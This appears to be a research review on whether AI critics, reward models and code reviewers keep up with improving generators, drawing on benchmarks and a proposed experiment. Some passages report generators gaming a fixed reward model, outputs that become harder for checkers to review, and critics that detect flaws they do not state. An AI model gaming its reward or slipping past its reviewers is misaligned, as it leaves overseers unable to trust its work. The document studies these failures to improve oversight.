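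The reward model in *EnGRICH* improved when it learned from human critiques. The paper scores the model's own critiques and its choices between two answers separately. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the claims in the model's critique, and matches each claim to at most one point. A model can therefore choose the right answer and still get a low score for its critique. But neither score tests whether a critique leads to a better revision.

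Critique-RL gives more direct evidence on correction because it rewards only verdicts in its first stage, then both verdicts and revisions in its second. Xi and colleagues ran the two stages twice with Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH benchmark, where the generator's first answers were right 36.9% of the time.

| Critic's training so far | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
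| Then rewards for verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Then rewards for verdicts and revisions | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Then rewards for verdicts again | 85.0% | 49.5% |
| Then rewards for both again | 86.5% | 51.0% |

Rewarding verdicts improved the revisions both times, although the first gain was small compared with the 12-point improvement in the verdicts. The first round of verdict rewards had a larger effect on AQuA, where half of the first answers were right, raising accuracy after revision from 46.5% to 54.7%. This makes sense, since avoiding false alarms matters more when there are more right answers that could be revised into wrong ones.

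When a perfect checker supplied the verdicts on which answers to leave alone, Critique-RL's critics still led to better revisions than the other critics, including those rewarded only for revisions. This held on each dataset and with both sizes of model. Learning to judge therefore seems to have improved the critics' advice as well as their verdicts, perhaps because a critic has to find an error before it can explain how to fix it. However, Critique-RL trains for up to 500 steps in each of its two stages, so some of its advantage could come from longer training.

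### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Many benchmarks for critics check only the verdict. One of these, CriticBench, counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate critiques from CriticBench. The table shows shares of all the critiques.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
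| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

People rated 78% of the critiques with a wrong verdict as high quality, compared with 68% of those with a right one. Fewer than a fifth of the critiques had a wrong verdict, so the difference may not be meaningful, but a right verdict was not a sign of a good critique in this sample.

RealCritic scores models on their corrections. A model reads a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. Because the same model writes both the critique and the correction, the benchmark tests how well it corrects solutions itself, not how well its critiques help another model.

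The test set has 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. About half are right, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%. The researchers preferred wrong solutions from strong models, because their more detailed reasoning gives a critic more to examine. For right solutions they preferred weak models, whose solutions sometimes contain faulty steps and are therefore harder to judge.

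The table shows the average accuracy of six models from 2024 when answering the questions themselves, when revising their own answers, and when correcting the solutions in the test set.

| Model | Own first answer | Own answer revised | Given solution corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
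| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models improved on the 50% they started from when correcting other models' solutions, but only o1-mini, a reasoning model, improved its own. Its first answers on College Math were right only 20.1% of the time, while every other model scored at least 40%, so some of its improvement may have come from fixing something other than its reasoning, such as the format of its answers.

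The right-hand column also depends on how well a model can solve the problems. Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solution they were given and answering from scratch. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, for example, would have gained almost 9 points. Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and tried to prevent it with careful instructions and a check on the outputs. RealCritic is stricter than a verdict test because a lucky verdict earns no credit. However, a high score still doesn't prove that the critique produced the right answer.

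The effects also varied greatly between subjects. On school mathematics and easier science questions, the models turned 30% to 45% of all the given solutions from wrong to right, which was most of the wrong ones. On harder science questions, they often turned 15% to 30% of all the solutions from right to wrong. A critic's ability to correct answers in one subject therefore does not reliably predict its ability in another.

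### Weighing the two sets of findings

These results conflict less than they appear to, because "discrimination" covers several skills. RewardBench tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers, CTRL and Critique-RL measure verdicts on one answer, and Tyen and colleagues asked models for the exact step where the reasoning fails. Knowing that step helps most in revising the answer. A model can choose the better of two answers without knowing where the reasoning fails, as when the judge of the two Rule 30 programs chose correctly but overlooked the main error in the program it rejected.

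Tyen and colleagues provide strong evidence, for the tasks they tested, that finding mistakes and fixing them are separable skills, because they gave the model the mistake's location and compared the results with those from a random location. However, they tested repair in only one model and on artificial puzzles. Xi and colleagues' perfect-checker test is the best evidence that judging and advising support each other, but their critics also differed in how much training they received. RCO's result shows that training for correction can improve ranking, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge.

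Starting accuracy explains part of the remaining disagreement. CTRL's supervised fine-tuning improved the verdicts but not the revisions. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct at the start, so revision could break few of them, and progress depended mainly on better advice.

Xi and colleagues' comparison of Critique-RL with CTRL's method, retrained on mathematics, also partly fits this explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, where 45.7% of first answers were right, Critique-RL's verdicts were 13.8 points more accurate than CTRL's, and its revisions were 4.5 points more accurate. On GSM8K, where 75.7% were right, its verdicts were only 7.0 points more accurate, but its revisions were 6.4 points more accurate. AQuA doesn't fit, because Critique-RL's advantage there was 6.4 points in verdicts but only 0.8 points in revisions.

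A developer who wants a critic for correction therefore can't choose one by its ranking score alone. Even a benchmark that measures corrections can mislead if its mix of right and wrong answers differs from the generator's. On a test set like RealCritic's, where half the solutions are right, the critic with a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 10% would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. But the same critic would lower a generator's accuracy from 90% to 84%.

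## Whether critique keeps pace with generation

As a generator improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain are usually harder to find. A critic built from the same improved model should also get better at finding them, but it may not improve as fast as the generator. If critique falls behind, a critic that helps today's generator could fail to help the next one, or make its answers worse.

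### Answering, judging and critiquing on one scale

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had five models of increasing capability summarise passages and critique their own summaries. People found faults in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. Even when people found a fault, the stronger models' summaries were harder to critique. But the stronger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, so their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to fault. Stronger models could also use the critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing from revising.

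A critic can improve in this way and still fail to mention faults that it is able to detect. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by the quality of the answer that each one produces:

- **Generation:** take a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** draw two answers and keep the one with the better verdict score.
- **Critique:** draw two answers and have the model critique each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

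Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time. If it gives two independent answers, exactly one is right 48% of the time, and the choice between them only matters in those cases. A perfect judge would raise accuracy to 84%. If the model picks the right answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, accuracy is 74.4%. If its critiques lead to the right answer in 70% of them, accuracy is 69.6%. This 4.8-point difference is the critique-discrimination gap, which measures how much better the model is at telling that an answer is flawed than at stating the flaw.

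For summaries, this gap was positive and stayed about the same size from the weakest model to the strongest. Both abilities improved, but critique didn't catch up with discrimination. On the artificial tasks, the gap was positive for logical formulas but negative for addition and reading comprehension. It may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension.

The gap can be negative, even though a model that can state a flaw should also be able to detect it. This can happen because the person filters the model's critiques but not its verdicts. When the model is unsure, it can guess at a fault, and the person will reject the guess if it is wrong.

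A gap can be positive even when the model has found no flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might instead recognise a contractor's writing style and predict faults because that contractor's summaries tend to have them. Their measurements on summaries also rely on human judgement, and people working without help missed most of the flaws that contractors had planted.

They were also cautious about their more encouraging result. They saw no strong reason to think that the improvement in self-critique with scale is a fundamental trend, and didn't know whether it would continue if reinforcement learning trained both the generator and the critic, since their models had been trained only to imitate people. Reinforcement learning on human ratings also rewards answers whose faults the raters miss, so it could make faults harder to find without making them rarer.

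A more recent experiment shows how this can go wrong for a judge that gives only scores. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, trained a code generator by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When they repeatedly refitted the reward model to a small stream of real execution results, the generator retained six times as much of the real reward. A judge may need a steady supply of correct verdicts to keep up with a generator that trains against it.

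### Producing an answer and checking one

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. In Saunders and colleagues' setup, it is the improvement from keeping the answer with the better verdict. In the example above, it is 14.4 points.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this gap in many openly available models. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap, even though they answered a fair share of questions correctly. Medium and large models always had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, but some medium-sized models had none when they only picked a verdict from a list of options. With some methods, a relative version of the gap grew by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in pre-training computation.

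Whether checking is easier than generating also depends on the task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between the two. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to test, as with many puzzles. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great writing and producing it, and researchers have no objective way to measure it.

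Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and training eight models on sentences stating them. Every model became able to check the facts before it became able to produce them, though production usually caught up with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but kept much of their ability to check them.

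GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar patterns when asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks both claims, it would accept only the right one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the other cases it would accept both or neither.

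More reasoning didn't close the gap between producing facts and checking them in these models. Smaller versions, trained on a larger model's outputs, had a wider gap, mainly because they were worse at producing facts. They were also worse at checking, and their ability to reject wrong statements, which a critic needs to find errors, fell more than their ability to accept right ones.

### Why better checking may not mean better correction

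The gap between a model's ability to produce facts and its ability to check them doesn't indicate how well it checks. The gap is zero for a model that can do neither, and also for one that does both perfectly. A shrinking gap can therefore be an improvement, as when Davidson and colleagues' models learned to produce the facts they could already recognise.

The basketball example also shows that knowing an answer is wrong can do little to help correct it. When GPT-5.4 rejects a score, it produces the right one only half the time. The score has no intermediate step for a critique to explain, whereas code often does.

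Another difficulty is that a critic has to find the errors a generator makes, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether models reject wrong answers that a user might suggest. A generator's own wrong answer was already probable under that model, so a critic built from the same model may be more likely to accept it.

Training on new information can also make a model's verdicts inconsistent. Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A critic trained this way could therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer write itself.

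### OpenAI's code reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described one of the few large-scale tests of a model reviewing its own output. OpenAI's Codex model writes code, and the same underlying model reviews it. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code submissions a day from outside the company.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the submissions that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written submissions. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both.

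The 7-point difference is fairly small, but the real difference could be larger. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and people may treat code differently when they didn't write it. More importantly, the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made. If it missed twice as many bugs in AI-written code, the percentage of comments that led to a change could stay the same.

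Another test, by Trębacz and colleagues, did look for missed bugs. They collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave a newer reviewer different amounts of computation to find them again. The newer reviewer found many of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it always found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, and its performance on AI-written code dropped faster as its computation was reduced.

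This suggests that bugs in AI-written code take more effort to find. However, the test set contains only bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer caught. It leaves out any kind of bug that every version misses, so the real difference could be larger.

OpenAI also limits what the deployed reviewer reports. A comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

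For example, suppose a bug would waste ten hours if it went unnoticed, a comment takes fifteen minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 7% chance of being correct. If the comment takes an hour to check, the threshold rises to 14%. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong before discovering that it was right. As bugs become subtler, comments may take longer to check, and fewer will be worth making.

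This rule also makes a lack of comments from the reviewer weak evidence that code is sound, because OpenAI accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. During training, OpenAI reverses these priorities and uses automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible. It trains the two kinds of checker separately, partly because when a generator learns to pass one checker, its output may also become harder for the other to review.

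Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but concede that there is "no clean direct measurement" of this. They rely on indirect evidence such as the 46% and 53% figures. They also report fewer cases of accepted code later needing a bug fix. This evidence is closer to the outcome that matters, but they don't give numbers, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

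### Critics weaker than their generators

Critique doesn't have to keep pace with generation exactly if a weak critic can still help a stronger generator. Xie and colleagues tested this by pairing their trained 32-billion-parameter critic with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's programs that passed their tests after up to five revisions.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
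|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 19.52% | 35.54% | 76.08% |
| GPT-4o | 20.61% | 35.18% | 76.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with CTRL | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

On CodeContests, the hardest set, GPT-4o gained nothing from five rounds of its own critiques but gained almost 5 points from the trained critic's critiques. The critic's base model solves only 7.88% of these problems by itself. On the other two sets, the base model is about as good as GPT-4o, so only CodeContests shows a weaker model helping a much stronger one. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic helped more than the trained one.

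The trained critic raised accuracy on CodeContests by 8.4 points with its usual generator. The gain with GPT-4o was smaller because GPT-4o had fewer wrong programs to fix, more right ones to break, and a somewhat higher break rate. The fix rate was almost the same, at about 10% of the programs that started out wrong. The two fix rates are hard to compare, though, because GPT-4o's wrong programs were probably on harder problems, and GPT-4o may also have been better at using the critiques.

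Xi and colleagues found that the benefit can shrink much more. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, their Critique-RL critic of the same size raised accuracy on MATH by 12.7 points. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the generator, another 7-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller set of similar problems, from 79.1% to 80.3%. The larger generator had less room to improve, but revision also removed a smaller share of its errors, a net 6% compared with 23% for the smaller generator. Xi and colleagues had also taught the smaller generator to follow critiques.

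On TheoremQA's university-level problems, the gain was about 2 points with either generator. But the critic's verdicts on the larger generator's answers were right only 46.6% of the time, compared with 78.6% if it had called every answer wrong.

A gain after critique doesn't prove that a weak critic found the errors. Xi and colleagues paired 7-billion-parameter critics with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which initially solved 21.6% of TheoremQA problems. A critic trained only by imitation raised this to 29.8%, and one trained with Critique-RL raised it to 30.4%. But the imitation-trained critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, about what it would score by approving nearly everything. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the reasoning model a second attempt.

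### What a larger critic adds

On writing tasks, Kim and colleagues compared critics of different sizes using the same original answer and reviser, and compared revisers of different sizes using the same original answer and critique. A judge rated the critiques, and WritingBench's evaluator measured how much each revision improved the answer. Both used a 10-point scale.

| What changed | Rating of the critique | Improvement from revision |
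|---|---|---|
| Qwen critic, 8B to 32B | +0.10 to +0.17 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Llama critic, 8B to 70B | +0.32 to +0.33 | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Qwen reviser, 4B or 8B to 32B | same critique | +0.31 to +0.38 |
| Llama reviser, 3B or 8B to 70B | same critique | +0.32 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that were rated higher, but the revisions were hardly better than with smaller critics. The size of the reviser made much more difference, even when the critique was the same. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its own answers, replacing a critic a quarter of its size with one its own size added only 0.02 points.

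One reason is that smaller revisers couldn't always carry out the larger critic's suggestions. In one case, the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The smaller critic suggested a few specific changes, such as adding a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic suggested making the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. Its critique was rated higher, but the reviser adopted only isolated parts of it. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

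*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) also found that making the critic larger brought limited gains. Revising with critiques from a 0.6-billion-parameter model led to better results, on average, than revising without a critique on all five benchmarks. In the critiques the researchers sampled and read, the 0.6-billion-parameter critic usually gave misleading advice in the same cases as a 32-billion-parameter one. When the larger critic was right, the smaller one might miss some errors but usually didn't mislead.

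So a critic can be much smaller than its generator and still be useful, but these results don't show that it can be arbitrarily bad. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* found that critiques from weaker models helped stronger models reason and follow instructions. When the researchers deliberately used the worst critiques, the strong model Phi-4 was slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts than with no critique.

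These experiments also leave open what happens at the top of the range, because an average improvement score can't distinguish between two reasons a larger critic might add little. The reviser may be unable to use its advice, which would mean critique is ahead of revision, or the larger critic may miss the same errors as the smaller one, which would mean critique is behind.

### Spending more computation on checking

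*DeepSeekMath-V2* tries to keep its checker ahead of its generator by using extra computation to make training data for the checker. As the generator writes harder proofs, people find them harder to label as right or wrong. The system therefore checks the difficult proofs many times and uses the results as labels. A model also checks the criticisms, a step the paper calls meta-verification. The checker trains on the new labels before it helps to train the generator again.

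A calculation shows why both kinds of checking are necessary. Suppose one check has a 20% chance of detecting a subtle error in a proof. Sixteen independent checks would have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But if each check also has a 5% chance of reporting an error in a sound proof, 16 checks would flag 56% of sound proofs.

Suppose meta-verification rejects 95% of the invented errors and keeps 90% of the real ones. The 16 checks would then catch the real error 96% of the time and wrongly fault 4% of sound proofs. Training on the resulting labels can teach the checker to find, in one attempt, errors that previously took many attempts to find.

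The procedure's weak point is its assumption that the checks are independent. If the model never detects a certain kind of error, 1,000 checks are no better than one. The procedure would then label a proof with that error as sound, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. Extra computation helps only with errors that the checker sometimes finds.

### Why critique might keep pace

The main argument that critique can keep pace with generation is that checking an output often takes less work than producing it. A reviewer can show that a program is wrong with a single input, while the author has to make it work for every input. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a similar advantage in mathematics, where he can check a specific counterexample in a few minutes but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He had AI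 check a few dozen published papers, and it reported mistakes in five, all of which were real. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, where his co-author had already found the same problem.

This advantage applies mainly to errors that can be shown briefly. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and finding out would require the slow kind of checking. Some questions may have no part that is easier to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of advice on climate change, which depends on difficult economic questions, and those depend on the effects of climate change.

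Another argument is that one model can both generate and critique, so the critic can use whatever the generator has learned. Trębacz and colleagues therefore expect the general ability of their generator and reviewer to improve together. A developer who trains a better generator may also get a better critic with little extra effort.

But a better model also changes which errors are left. A reasoning model checks its work before answering and removes the mistakes it notices, so only the mistakes it missed reach the critic. This may be why Tsui's models caught so few of the errors that other models had made and left uncorrected. A critic with the same abilities and information might do no better on them.

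### Why critique might fall behind

The most serious concern is therefore that the generator and critic share blind spots. This can happen even when they are different models trained by different companies. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash failed on the same stock-price questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

The best way to address blind spots that a critic shares with the generator is to give the critic information or tools the generator didn't have. OpenAI's reviewer got better at finding serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. A failing test reveals a bug even if the model would have missed it by reading. However, the critic still has to think of the right test, and many answers can't be run.

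Selecting the outputs a judge rates highest can also expose its blind spots, even when the generator isn't trying to deceive it. In another of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a language model tried to write programs that would fool a judge and failed. But picking the judge's top-rated programs from a set of honest attempts still produced programs that it greatly overrated. As the number of candidates grew, the weaker of their judges lost more of the benefit that a perfect judge would have provided. A stronger judge was significantly more robust, so improving the critic helps.

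A critic might also detect flaws without stating them. The main evidence is the steady critique-discrimination gap that Saunders and colleagues found on summaries, and they warn that some problems may be hard for a model to put into words. However, their critics learned only by imitation, and critics rewarded for successful revisions may do better. Critics trained with that reward do produce better revisions, but it's unclear whether the gap has shrunk, because discrimination may have improved as well.

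On the hardest questions, there may be no way to tell whether a critique is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers topics such as ethics, where people can't look up or test the answer. The researchers collected 951 critiques of arguments and had people with relevant expertise rate them.

Three people gave a critique between 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The critique was of an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique's objection was that the first premise already contains a moral claim. But that premise only reports what someone believes, and the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. If the model had been supplying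 rewards, it would have reinforced a bad critique.

Cooper and colleagues reply that people can often agree on whether an argument is good without agreeing on the final answer. More capable models came closer to the human ratings, so skill at judging such critiques seems to improve with capability. But extra reasoning typically didn't help, which is discouraging for plans to keep critics ahead by giving them more time. The ratings are also partly subjective, and the model-written critiques in the dataset are often weak and easy to recognise, so a judge could score well by marking down whatever looks model-written.

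Even in mathematics, where answers are clear, a model that judges solutions can fail on hard problems. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studied systems in which a model scores partial solutions to decide which ones to continue. These systems had trouble with harder problems and with problems unlike their training data, and the researchers traced this to failures of the scoring model. They suggest relying less on its scores.

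The arguments that critique can keep pace with generation are therefore strongest where a critic can demonstrate an error, for example by running a program or producing a counterexample, and weakest where the only evidence is another model's opinion.

### A measurement that could decide

An experiment could settle much of this for code, where hidden tests can identify wrong programs without the critic's help:

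1. Take several generators of increasing ability from one model family, and have each write programs for the same problems. Use thorough hidden tests to find out which programs are wrong.
2. Have a critic built from each model review every generator's programs, with a fixed amount of computation relative to the cost of writing them. Some critics will then be weaker than the generator, some equal and some stronger.
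3. Set each critic to reject the same share of right programs, such as 5%. Measure how many wrong programs it rejects, and how many critiques state a fault that the hidden tests confirm.
4. Have the generator revise each program with the critique and, separately, without it. Compare the fix and break rates.
5. Repeat everything after reinforcement learning, once with the critic's judgement as part of the generator's reward and once without it.

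The natural comparison is between each generator and the critic built from the same model. As the models improve, the results could follow several patterns:

| Wrong programs rejected | Real faults stated | Extra fixes due to the critique | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Critique is keeping pace |
| Steady | Falling | Falling | The critic detects flaws that it doesn't state |
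| Falling | Falling | Falling | The critic is missing the newer errors |
| Steady | Steady | Falling | The generator can't use the critiques, or needs them less |

If the results got worse only when the critic's judgement was part of the reward, the generator would probably be learning to produce errors the critic misses. Comparing generators on the same problems would also help separate subtler errors from harder problems. If an old and a new generator both get a problem wrong, and the critic finds only the old generator's error, the new error is subtler.

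By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 385 wrong programs from each generator to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of faults the critic states. A generator that is wrong 5% of the time would have to write about 7,700 programs to produce that many.

The result should also include the number of undetected errors, because a critic can catch a smaller share of errors while the code gets safer. Suppose one generator makes errors in 20% of its programs and its critic finds 60% of them, leaving undetected errors in 8% of programs. If the next generator makes errors in only 5% and its critic finds 40%, the share of programs with undetected errors falls to 3%. But if developers use the new generator to write three times as many programs, the total number of undetected errors rises by an eighth.
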